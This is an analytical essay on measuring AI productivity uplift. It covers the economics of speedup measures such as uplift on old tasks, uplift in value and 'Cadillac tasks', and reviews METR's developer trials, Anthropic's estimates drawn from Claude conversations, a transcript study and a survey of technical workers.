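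Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers with full knowledge of the code about a year. To finish in 11 days, those three would have had to work 33 times as fast. If speed grows in proportion to headcount, 100 engineers could also have finished in that time. If speed grows only with the square root of headcount (an exponent of 0.5), about 3,300 would have been needed, supposing that so many could work on the port at all.

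All of these figures depend on an estimate by someone whose employer sells the AI. The estimate might be too low, since Gergely describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take 18. If this one had also taken twice as long as planned, it would have needed six engineer-years. But the 11 days leave out some of the work. The team later fixed 19 known faults that the port had introduced and went through 11 rounds of security review. By 8 July, 66 days after the start, the Rust version was publicly available only as a preview, although Anthropic already used it in its own product, Claude Code. Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy. Three engineer-years in 66 days is the pace of 17 engineers, if Sumner's estimate for people also includes such later work.

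The translation of Bun adds nothing to a count of replaced employees if the count covers only work that people did before. Sumner writes that the team would never have done the port by hand, because they would have had to stop improving the program for a year. Measured by spending, the port was worth about one engineer for a year. Sumner puts the cost at $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, which Gergely compares to the annual base salary of a software engineer at a mid-tier American company. Anthropic's own cost was lower, so the $165,000 doesn't show what the company would have been willing to pay.

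The port's headcount equivalent is the number of additional engineers who, working on whatever was most useful, would have left Bun as well off. They would probably have fixed bugs one at a time, which Sumner says was the realistic alternative. The Rust version fixes 128 bugs and is 2% to 5% faster. In a test of 2,000 builds, it used 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the old version. If two additional engineers could have made equally valuable improvements in a year, the port was worth two engineer-years, even though doing it by hand would have taken three. Apart from the benefit of having it a year sooner, it can hardly have been worth more than three, because three additional engineers who knew the code could have done the port themselves in a year.

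## Why one tool yields several speedup figures

Translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineer-years, but the result may have been worth less than three engineer-years of work. A similar gap can appear in an ordinary working week, because people who get AI do more of the tasks it speeds up. The measured speedup then depends on whether it is calculated for the tasks they did before or the tasks they do now.

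Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a mathematical note for METR, define three measures to deal with this. Uplift on old tasks is the time that a person's pre-AI tasks took without AI, divided by the time the same tasks take with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks she does now that she has AI, whether or not she uses AI for each of them. Uplift in value is the factor by which the worth of her work rises once she has rearranged her time. Under certain assumptions,

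uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

### A forty-hour week

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on other work, such as reading and writing papers. AI makes her coding five times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest. The same week's work now takes 24 hours, 4 of coding and 20 of other work, so her uplift on old tasks is 40/24, or 1.67x.

She still works 40 hours, so the gain in value depends on how she uses the 16 hours AI saves her. We can measure each kind of work by the hours it takes without AI, and assume that the value of her week is the square root of (coding × other work), a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights. Her best choice is then to keep dividing her time equally. She now completes 100 hours' worth of coding and 20 of other work, so the value rises from 20 to √(100 × 20), or about 44.7, an uplift of √5, or about 2.24x. Without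 AI, the new week's work would have taken her 120 hours instead of 40, so her uplift on new tasks is 3x.

Anyone who looked only at the tasks she did with AI would report a factor of 5, as would anyone who counted her code.

The first half of the inequality holds because she can match the value of her old week in less time than it takes to repeat it. With AI, repeating the old week would take 24 hours, but she could produce something just as valuable in 17.9 hours by spending 8.9 hours on each kind of work. Uplift on old tasks leaves out this gain from rearranging her time.

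The second half holds because nobody without AI would choose the new mix. To produce the same value unaided, she would spend 44.7 hours on each kind of work, about 89 in total, rather than 100 hours on coding alone. Counting 120 hours therefore overstates how much AI has helped her. Since 89 hours is 2.24 times her actual week, she would have to work 2.24 times as fast without AI to be equally productive. Uplift in value is thus the one-person counterpart of serial labour acceleration. The weaker reading of Anthropic's fourfold claim, about how long this week's tasks would take without AI, corresponds to uplift on new tasks.

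The measures differ more when the speedup is larger. For the engineer in METR's earlier example, whose pull requests take half as long with AI, they are 1.33x, 1.41x and 1.5x. METR also works through a fivefold speedup, which gives the researcher's figures of 1.67x, 2.24x and 3x.

### The assumptions, and a parallel with prices

Cunningham and Whitfill prove the inequality for a person who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to maximise some objective, such as profit or the number of papers she produces. They assume that more work on any task adds value, that AI makes no task slower, and that there is a single best way to divide the time. They also assume that she knows how much AI speeds up each task, since she could not otherwise choose that division.

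The last assumption is that value is homogeneous of degree one, which means that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. If returns diminish, value can rise by less than the uplift on old tasks. Suppose that doubling all the researcher's work makes her week worth only 41% more. The value of her week then rises by a factor of 1.5, less than the 1.67x uplift on old tasks. One can still define uplift in value as the factor by which she would have to lengthen her week without AI to produce the same value. That factor is still 2.24x. This definition also works when the objective only ranks outcomes and "twice as valuable" has no meaning.

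Economists have the same problem when they measure the cost of living. If beef becomes much cheaper, shoppers buy more beef and less chicken. A Laspeyres index compares the old and new cost of what they used to buy, and understates how much they gain. A Paasche index compares the old and new cost of what they buy now, and overstates the gain. A Konüs index measures the true change, which is the change in the least they must spend to live equally well. For the researcher, the time a task takes is its price. The time she needs has fallen by 40% for the old mix of work, by 67% for the new mix, and by 55% for producing the same value. METR traces the inequality between these measures to work by the economist Konüs in 1924.

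### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks is most misleading when people take up a task only because AI has made it quick. METR calls this a "Cadillac task" if its value is much lower than the time saved suggests. The name comes from an analogy in Cunningham's draft *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026), which compares AI to cutting the price of a Cadillac, a luxury car, to the price of a Toyota. A Toyota driver who switches is better off, but by much less than the old difference in price, which he had never been willing to pay.

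Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them began building apps for personal use when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Work that would once have taken him months now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain. But he had built almost no such apps before, even after earlier tools had made it easier, so they can't have been worth much effort to him.

Suppose an app used to take 100 hours to build and now takes one, and he builds five a month. The new-task calculation gives a saving of 495 hours a month. If he would not have built any app that took more than five hours, each is worth at most five hours of his time, so his gain is at most 20 hours. Cunningham and Whitfill show this kind of overestimate with a demand curve, which plots how many apps he would build at each build time. The gain in value is the area under the curve between the new build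 time and the old one. The new-task calculation replaces that area with a rectangle as wide as the number of apps he builds now, and for a Cadillac task most of the rectangle lies above the curve.

A single Cadillac task can account for most of the speedup measured over a whole week. METR imagines an academic who spends four hours of her 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI doesn't help with anything else, her uplift on new tasks is 3.9x, because the week's work would have taken 156 hours (36 + 120) without it. If the website is worth as much as eight hours of her usual work, the value of her week has risen by only 10%. Cunningham's own example is literature reviews, where five minutes a day with ChatGPT might replace eight hours of reading, so he seems to do 16 hours' work in an eight-hour day. He guesses that his true gain is much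 lower than a doubling, because he would not otherwise spend his time on most of the things AI speeds up.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. This included interactive data dashboards, small tools, documentation and exploratory work. Some of it may be valuable. For example, one researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to the same problem, which could lead to a better result than any single approach. The 27% therefore measures how much the mix of tasks has changed, and the added tasks may not all be Cadillac tasks.

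Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that such tasks partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while GDP and total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs) are still growing only modestly.

### Amdahl's law

Uplift on old tasks has a ceiling, which depends on how much of the old work AI leaves untouched. Let f be the share of a person's time that goes to work AI cannot speed up, and suppose that AI makes the rest β times as fast. Work that used to take one hour then takes f + (1 − f)/β hours, so the speedup is

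1 / (f + (1 − f)/β).

As β grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/f. This is Amdahl's law. For the researcher, f is one half, so her uplift on old tasks cannot exceed 2x. A fivefold speedup of coding brings her to 1.67x, and a fiftyfold speedup would bring her only to 1.96x. Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector who writes reports faster with AI but still has to travel to each property. If travel and inspections fill 30 of his 40 hours, AI that wrote the reports instantly would speed up his old week by only a third.

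Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, considered computers that split a calculation among many processors, where some steps must still run one after another. Two decades later, in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson used timings from a 1,024-processor machine to argue that the law's assumptions no longer suited such computers. People who get more processors usually run larger problems instead of finishing the same problem sooner. He therefore compared how long one processor and N processors would take on the larger problem. If the steps that must run one after another take a fraction s of the running time on N processors, one processor would take s + N(1 − s) times as long.

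With the researcher's numbers, this formula gives 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 3. Gustafson's speedup is the same calculation as uplift on new tasks, and Amdahl's is the same as uplift on old tasks. Neither formula includes the value of solving a larger problem.

### What reallocation changes

The value of the researcher's work can rise above Amdahl's ceiling if extra coding can make up for other work. How far it rises depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, written ε. If a share s of her time before AI went to tasks that AI makes β times as fast, Cunningham gives her uplift in value as

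((1 − s) + s × β^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1)).

The table applies this to her case, in which she spent half her time coding before AI and had a fivefold speedup. It also gives the hours she would choose to spend coding afterwards.

| Elasticity of substitution | Hours of coding with AI | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 6.7 | 1.67x | 1.67x | 1.67x |
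| 0.5 | 12.4 | 1.67x | 1.91x | 2.24x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 20 | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |
| 2 | 33.3 | 1.67x | 3x | 4.33x |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 40 | 1.67x | 5x | 5x |

If every hour's worth of coding needs an hour of other work, she can't gain from changing the mix. All three measures then give the same figure, so Amdahl's 2x ceiling applies to value as well. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on value rises to 4x, the same limit that stopped unlimited AI labour from being worth more than a fourfold increase in researchers. At an elasticity of one or more, there is no ceiling. With Cobb-Douglas weights, making coding 100 times as fast would make her week ten times as valuable.

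An observer who knew how she divided her time before and after AI could estimate the elasticity. It would be about 2 if her coding time rose from 20 to 33 hours, and about 0.5 if it fell to 12 hours. An observer who knew only one of the two divisions could make large errors. Suppose AI makes 10% of someone's work five times as fast, and the elasticity is 2. Cunningham calculates that her output rises by 40% if that work took 10% of her time before AI, but by only 8.7% if it takes 10% afterwards.

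The formula also assumes that the elasticity stays the same no matter how much AI speeds up the task. Cunningham doubts this and compares AI to a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. A small drop in the price would hardly change what people buy, but after a large enough drop they would use gold in place of steel or bronze. For such large changes, he would prefer to trace the whole demand curve.

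### Hulten's theorem

None of this matters much for small speedups. According to Hulten's theorem, a result from growth economics, a small improvement in one task raises total output by the percentage improvement times the task's share. According to Cunningham, if AI makes half of someone's work 1.1 times as fast, her output rises by 4.8% to 5% for any elasticity between 0 and 2.

For larger speedups, economists often multiply the task's share by the natural logarithm of the speedup. The researcher's share is 0.5 and the logarithm of 5 is 1.61, which gives 0.80. Converted back from a logarithm, this is 2.24x, the same as her uplift in value under the Cobb-Douglas function. The two figures match because this version of the theorem, as Cunningham and Whitfill explain, assumes that a task that takes 1% less time gets done 1% more often, so the hours spent on it stay the same. If the true elasticity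 were 0.5 or 2, the uplift in value would be 1.91x or 3x, but the method would still give 2.24x.

Anthropic used the theorem to estimate how much its AI could add to American productivity. It had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 user conversations would take with and without AI. The average time saving was about 80%, or a fivefold speedup. Anthropic matched the conversations to O*NET, a catalogue of the tasks in each American occupation, and weighted them by workers' time and pay. It concluded that labour productivity could grow by an extra 1.8% a year for ten years if everyone adopted the models of the time.

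METR summarises the calculation as a fivefold speedup on 11% of work, for a total gain of about 17%. METR thinks this result is more likely too high than too low, even though the use of weights from the old mix of tasks might suggest the opposite. Each O*NET task is really a group of tasks, and people can change what they do within the group. Suppose a translator spends ten hours a week translating, and before AI only one of those hours went to simple texts, which AI lets her translate five times as fast. With AI, she spends all ten hours on simple texts. Her time on "translation" has not changed, and every text she translates with AI shows a fivefold speedup, but her uplift on her old translations is only 1.09x. If people change their tasks enough within each group, Anthropic could see a very high speedup on the tasks it observes even if there is almost no gain in value.

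Anthropic acknowledges other sources of error. Its estimates don't include the time people spend checking and improving Claude's work after the conversation, and people probably bring Claude the tasks on which it helps most.

### When the order breaks down

People divide their time according to how much they believe AI helps, and they may be wrong. Suppose the researcher thinks AI speeds up her other work rather than her coding, so she spends 35 hours on other work and 5 on coding. Those tasks would have taken her 60 hours without AI, so her uplift on new tasks is 1.5x and her uplift in value is 1.48x. Both are below her uplift on old tasks, which is still 1.67x. Her uplift this week might also be low because she is spending time learning to use AI for tasks where it will help her later.

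A worker's aims may also differ from the employer's. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) points out that AI can improve workers' welfare in ways that standard productivity figures miss, by letting them do the same work with less effort or swap routine tasks for more fulfilling ones. If the researcher finishes her old week's work in 24 hours and rests for the other 16, her uplift on old tasks is 1.67x, but her employer gets no more output than before.

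Changes in quality, which timing the work would not reveal, can make either half of the inequality false. In the experiment that began in August 2025, some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or how much they documented and tested it, depended on whether they could use AI. If the researcher's AI-assisted code is worth half as much as the code she used to write, her uplift in value is only 1.58x, less than the 1.67x on old tasks. If it is worth twice as much, her uplift in value is 3.16x, more than the 3x on new tasks.

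Some new tasks also have no meaningful completion time without AI. A backend engineer at Anthropic, who normally works on the parts of a program that users don't see, built a complex user interface with Claude and said they could not have done it alone. The uplift on such a task is infinite, so it sets no upper limit on the value of the work.

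## Timing work with and without AI

To estimate a speedup factor, researchers can randomly select the tasks on which people may use AI, then compare completion times with and without it. Such a trial measures unaided times directly, but people are increasingly unwilling to work without AI. Researchers can also use records of AI-assisted work, which are plentiful and inexpensive to collect, but they must then estimate, usually with another language model, how long the work would have taken by hand.

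### A trial with the tools of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR paid 16 open-source developers $150 an hour to work on projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

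Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs and missing features, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They then forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin flip determined whether AI was allowed for the issue. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI was not allowed, developers could still use search engines. They submitted the finished code to the project's usual review and reported how long they had worked on it before and after the review.

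Developers in METR's trial described each issue before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests, and found increases of 14% to 51%. AI can raise these counts without producing more useful work, for instance by writing wordier code. In METR's trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected an issue to take without it. They also took 19% longer, so counting lines per hour would have made them look roughly 24% more productive. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, with a single study typically using five.

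The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. The table compares the measured effect with what people had expected. METR asked the developers, 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning for predictions.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 1.64x |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 1.61x |
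| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% longer | 0.84x |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% longer. By chance, the issues with AI allowed were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, so Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression. Comparing average times without the correction would have given 34% longer.

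The developers were fairly good at telling long issues from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. They were wrong about the effect of AI, and many hours of using it during the trial barely changed their minds.

### Possible causes of the slowdown

The developers were free to ignore AI, so having the option should not have slowed them down on average if they cared only about speed and knew when AI would help. The slowdown therefore suggests that they misjudged when to use it, or that they accepted slower work because it was easier. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among five likely causes. They found the evidence unclear on whether developers traded speed for ease, although some developers said that working with AI took less effort.

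The developers' knowledge of their projects and the size and age of the code are two other likely causes of the slowdown. METR's comparison of maintainers with contractors showed that people work much faster on code they know, so an AI tool helps them less than it would help a newcomer. The slowdown was larger on issues that developers were more familiar with.

The remaining two causes are that the AI tools were unreliable and that they did not use the developers' unwritten knowledge of their projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Screen recordings of 74 issues show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible on screen. Checking and cleaning up took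 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

Becker and colleagues also tested whether the trial's design could have produced the result. They found only three cases of cheating in 54 recordings. More than half of the developers were new to Cursor, but those who had used it before were slowed down by a similar amount. Developers also showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. These comparisons all use small subsets of the data, so they only suggest causes.

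The result applies to early-2025 tools and to people working on mature code they know very well. Becker and colleagues considered it compatible with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected better tools to speed up even these developers. They had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for issues in some of the same projects, but typically left out documentation, tests or the required formatting. A developer who uses such a solution still has to understand it and add what is missing, which can take longer than writing it all from scratch.

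### The trial with late-2025 tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. This trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, including smaller and newer projects. The tools now included coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

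| Trial and developers | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x |

Both late-2025 intervals are consistent with AI having made no difference. AI appears to have slowed the returning developers down at first and sped them up later, but they are only 10 of the original 16 and may differ from the six who did not return.

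METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, mainly because they leave out developers who refused to work without AI and tasks that participants held back. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, and wrote, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

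A single task of this kind can greatly change the measured speedup. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The whole list takes 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speedup of 1.9x. If she holds back the tenth task, the trial shows no speedup. The result also depends on the method of averaging. METR's early-2025 analysis used the logarithm of each task's time, which gives a long task no more weight than a short one. With that method, the full list would show a speedup of only about 1.26x.

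Some developers did not finish all of the tasks they had submitted that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If developers mostly give up on the tasks that take longest without AI, the average time recorded without AI is too low, and the comparison underestimates how much AI helps.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It attributes the refusals and withheld tasks mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, but thinks the lower pay probably contributed. Since the pay fell while the tools improved, comparing the two trials cannot separate their effects.

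Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting their time. A developer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and fifty minutes on something else while it runs. If she records an hour for the agent's task, she overstates her own work on it sixfold. METR considers the times reported by these developers unreliable.

The selection problems seem to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the developers missing from the trial are probably the heaviest AI users. Based on conversations with participants, METR believes AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it regards the trial as only very weak evidence of how much more.

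### Why trials get harder as tools improve

Taking part in such a trial slows developers down more as AI gets better. If AI makes a developer's tasks X times as fast, and she has to do a random half of them without it, her work takes (1 + X)/2 times as long as it would with AI throughout. That is 10% longer at a speedup of 1.2x, twice as long at 3x, and 5.5 times as long at 10x. The developers who would show the largest effect therefore slow down the most. An organisation that pays by the hour also has to pay for more hours of unaided work for each comparison.

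METR has considered offering higher pay and running shorter, more intensive trials, which could persuade more people to accept the rules. It has also considered assigning each person to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. People would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and differences between people would add more noise, making a real effect harder to detect. Another option is to give everyone the same task. This would prevent participants from holding back the tasks on which AI helps most, but what the result applies to would depend on the task the researchers chose.

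METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this last design in which every participant had AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Limiting active human time avoids counting the time an agent works alone as the participant's own.

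The pilot measures how much the newer model adds over the older one, but not how much either helps compared with no AI. If another experiment found that people with Opus 4.6 reached the same result 1.5 times as fast as people without AI, then people with Fable 5 would be 1.5 × 1.8, or 2.7, times as fast as people without AI. The two speedups can be multiplied only if both experiments use the same task and the same target. Making a script run faster gives the AI a clear score to improve, which much research lacks.

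A recent comparison in industry suggests that such clear tasks can mislead. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compares robotics engineers' work with AI agents on two days to work without AI. Results with the agent were as good or better on both days for only one task, which consisted largely of repetitive code and which the engineers already understood well. The researchers had expected more because a language model could perform key steps of the tasks in their earlier, tidier tests. They consider the engineers' inexperience with agents a major factor. The gap in code quality and readability narrowed between the two days, but the gap in whether the code worked mostly remained. Two days are too short to show how well the engineers would do after months of practice.

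### Estimating time from conversations

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, estimated how long a set of AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI, so they did not need anyone to do the tasks unaided. They divided this estimate by the time the tasks took with AI to get what METR calls a time savings factor. Anthropic's estimate of the gain in American productivity is based on this study.

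For each of the 100,000 conversations, Tamkin and McCrory asked Claude how many hours a competent professional would need for the work, given the necessary skills, background information and tools. In a separate prompt, they asked how many minutes the user had spent, and told Claude to consider typing, reading, thinking and checking, as well as directly relevant work outside the conversation. Claude had to infer this from the text, so even the time with AI is an estimate. Because Claude sometimes gave extreme answers, such as several years for a programming task, they took the median for each type of task and then averaged across types.

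On average, the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours without AI. The time saving averaged about 80%, but it was only 20% for checking diagnostic images (a 1.25x speedup) and about 95% for compiling information from reports (20x). For one curriculum task, Claude estimated 4.5 hours without AI and 11 minutes with it, a speedup of about 25x. When savings are this large, a small error in the estimated saving greatly changes the speedup factor. For example, an estimate of 95% instead of 90% doubles the factor from 10x to 20x.

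The factor also depends on work that the conversation doesn't show. A task that takes 84 minutes by hand and 17 with AI has a factor of 4.9. If the user then spends 20 minutes checking and correcting the result elsewhere, the factor falls to 2.3. If the task would also have taken only 56 minutes by hand, it falls further, to 1.5. Tamkin and McCrory note that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings than theirs. They suggest that this may be partly because of unseen work and partly because those trials used older models.

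Tamkin and McCrory checked Claude's estimates of unaided time in two ways. Rewording the prompt made little difference, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions on a logarithmic scale. Stable estimates could still be consistently wrong, so the researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their actual hours. Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times, also on a logarithmic scale. The developers' own advance estimates, made with full knowledge of the code, reached 0.67.

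A correlation measures how well estimates separate long tasks from short ones, but not whether they are right on average. If Claude had doubled every estimate, the correlation would have been the same, but every time savings factor would have doubled. In this test, Claude tended to estimate too high overall, overestimating short tasks and underestimating long ones, so the factors for short tasks are probably inflated. The test also covers only software tasks and does not check the estimates of how long people spent working with Claude.

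*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use Codex, relies on a similar method. A model estimated how many minutes of active work an experienced person would need for each request. On 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website, its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. This is some evidence that the model can rank problems by length. It is little evidence that the model can estimate the hours an ordinary engineer would need for work in a large codebase, because contest problems are self-contained and the five fastest solvers are far from typical.

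### Estimating time from coding transcripts

METR's transcript study, by Amy Deng, improves on one half of this ratio, the time spent working with AI, by using the times at which people typed their messages. METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It divided each day into 10-minute windows and counted every window in which a person typed at least one message. If someone used several sessions in the same window, METR counted that window only once.

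This is a rough measure of working time. If someone sends one message every half hour and spends the rest of the time studying the agent's code, METR counts only ten minutes of each half hour, which triples her time savings factor. If she sends a message in a few seconds and goes back to an unrelated task, METR still counts ten minutes, which lowers the factor.

The language model GPT-4o shortened the transcripts but kept the changes to the code. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. The estimate excluded work the user had rejected or abandoned, setting up agents, and fixing trivial bugs the agent had introduced. The time the user spent on such work still counted as time with AI, so failures lowered the speedup factor. The seven users' average speedup factors ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

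METR checked GPT-5's estimates against only 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and another estimated eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. GPT-5's figures were typically within a factor of two to three of these, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. This is not directly comparable with the 0.67 for developers in Anthropic's test, because those developers were predicting recorded times, whereas GPT-5 was matching other people's guesses about work that nobody had done by hand. METR concludes that the method can distinguish savings of 1x, 10x and 100x, but the figures for individuals are approximate.

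### Why the factor is a soft upper bound

METR treats these factors as upper bounds partly because GPT-5 usually estimated longer times than people did. It tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also assessed each transcript separately, so it could count work that the user later undid or had to repeat. Another reason is that staff specialise and often do their usual tasks faster than the generic experienced engineer whose time GPT-5 was estimating. When METR asked several staff members to estimate their own savings on a few days' work, every answer was below the figure from the transcripts.

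Some of the saved time also had little value, because staff used Claude Code for "Cadillac tasks" they would otherwise have skipped. METR examined eight pull requests from one person, and such tasks made up 3.5 of them and about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If these tasks had no value, a speedup factor of 5 across all eight would fall to about 2.7.

The transcripts also leave out everything people did without Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with it, which makes her coding four times as fast, and four hours in meetings that AI does not speed up. METR puts her total uplift at 2.5x, which is correct if four hours is her coding time with AI. The same coding would take 16 hours by hand and the meetings still take four, so she does 20 hours' worth of work in eight. In the terms used earlier, 2.5x is her uplift on new tasks.

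If she instead spent four hours coding and four in meetings before she had AI, and still has only that work to do, the coding now takes one hour. She finishes in five hours instead of eight, so her uplift on old tasks is 1.6x. If the value of her day is the square root of (coding × meetings), as in the earlier Cobb-Douglas example, her uplift in value is 2x, which is between 1.6x and the previous answer.

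METR calls the upper bound soft because AI could help even more with work that the transcripts don't cover. Suppose the researcher spends two of her four remaining hours reading and writing with a chatbot that makes her 10 times faster. Her day's work would then have taken 38 hours without AI, and her uplift on new tasks would be 4.75x, higher than the 4x on coding. METR thinks this is unlikely for its own staff.

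The person with the highest factor also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3 main sessions on active days, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the other six. Days with more parallel sessions generally had higher factors. METR assigned tasks one by one in its trials, so it may have missed some of this gain. But the pattern depends heavily on one of seven people, and tasks people add because an agent is free may be less valuable than their other tasks.

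The transcripts and the late-2025 trial give very different figures for similar tools. The trial probably underestimates the effect of AI and the transcripts probably overestimate it, but the true effect for a given group may not lie between the two figures, because METR's staff and the open-source developers are different people doing different work. METR proposes testing whether the time savings factor from transcripts can predict the uplift measured in a randomised trial, which would still require people to do some of the work without AI.

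## What workers report about their own uplift

Researchers can also ask people how much AI helps them, and Anthropic's claim of a fourfold productivity uplift comes from such a survey. Surveys are cheap, nobody has to work without AI, and a company can ask about a model it has not released. But respondents have to imagine their work without AI, and the developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

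### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They had been programming for 12 years on average, but had used coding agents for only seven months. Half of them regularly used Claude Code.

The survey had one question about speed and three about value. The speed question concerned how much longer people's tasks would take without AI. The value questions were:

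- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
- how many copies of themselves, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them;
- what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI.

If respondents think of the tasks they do now, the speed question measures uplift on new tasks. The months question measures uplift in value, and the copies question measures parallel labour acceleration for one person.

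Answers about speed and value can differ widely for the same work. The academic's website, for example, brought her uplift on new tasks to 3.9x but raised the value of her week by only 10%.

The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for the three value questions. METR had expected such tasks to push the speed figure above the value figures, and was surprised that the gap was not larger. One of the value questions also covered other dates, and the median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what developers in METR's trial believed at the time, so respondents may be correctly remembering what they believed then, but that belief may have been mistaken.

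METR used a convenience sample, recruiting people it could easily reach through GitHub, university and conference directories, its staff's contacts and the social network X. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who finish a long survey about AI may have unusual views on it. The medians for these 349 people may not hold for engineers in general or for the staff of AI companies.

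METR removed 10 of the original 359 responses because each had several problems, such as large contradictions between answers. About two thirds of respondents gave at least one answer that METR's checks flagged, most often percentages of working time that added up to far more than 100%. Filtering responses more or less strictly made little difference to most of the main results, although the 3x figure for speed was somewhat sensitive to it.

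### Months, copies and fractions

Answers to the copies question were not clearly higher than answers to the months question, although METR had expected them to be. Extra people usually add less than extra time, so someone who needed two months to match last month's value should need more than two copies to match it in one month (four, if output grows with the square root of headcount).

One possible reason is that two or three copies can work on separate projects with little loss. Another is that people have one rough impression of how much AI helps them and use it to answer both questions. METR also notes that respondents could have guessed it was checking their consistency and adjusted their answers.

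The answers about fractions differed noticeably from the answers about time, which was a second surprise. METR intended the two questions to be roughly equivalent, since someone who would have needed two months without AI should say that she would have produced half the value in one. Diminishing returns could explain a difference in one direction, with fractions implying less uplift than times. If the value of her work grows with the square root of the time she spends, one month without AI would produce 71% of what two months would, so she would report an uplift of 2x in months but only 1.4x as a fraction.

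The wording of a question about value can change the median answer considerably. Two surveys of the same people, with differently worded questions about value, could produce medians of 1.4x and 2x even if the AI had not changed.

### Low answers from METR staff and very high ones elsewhere

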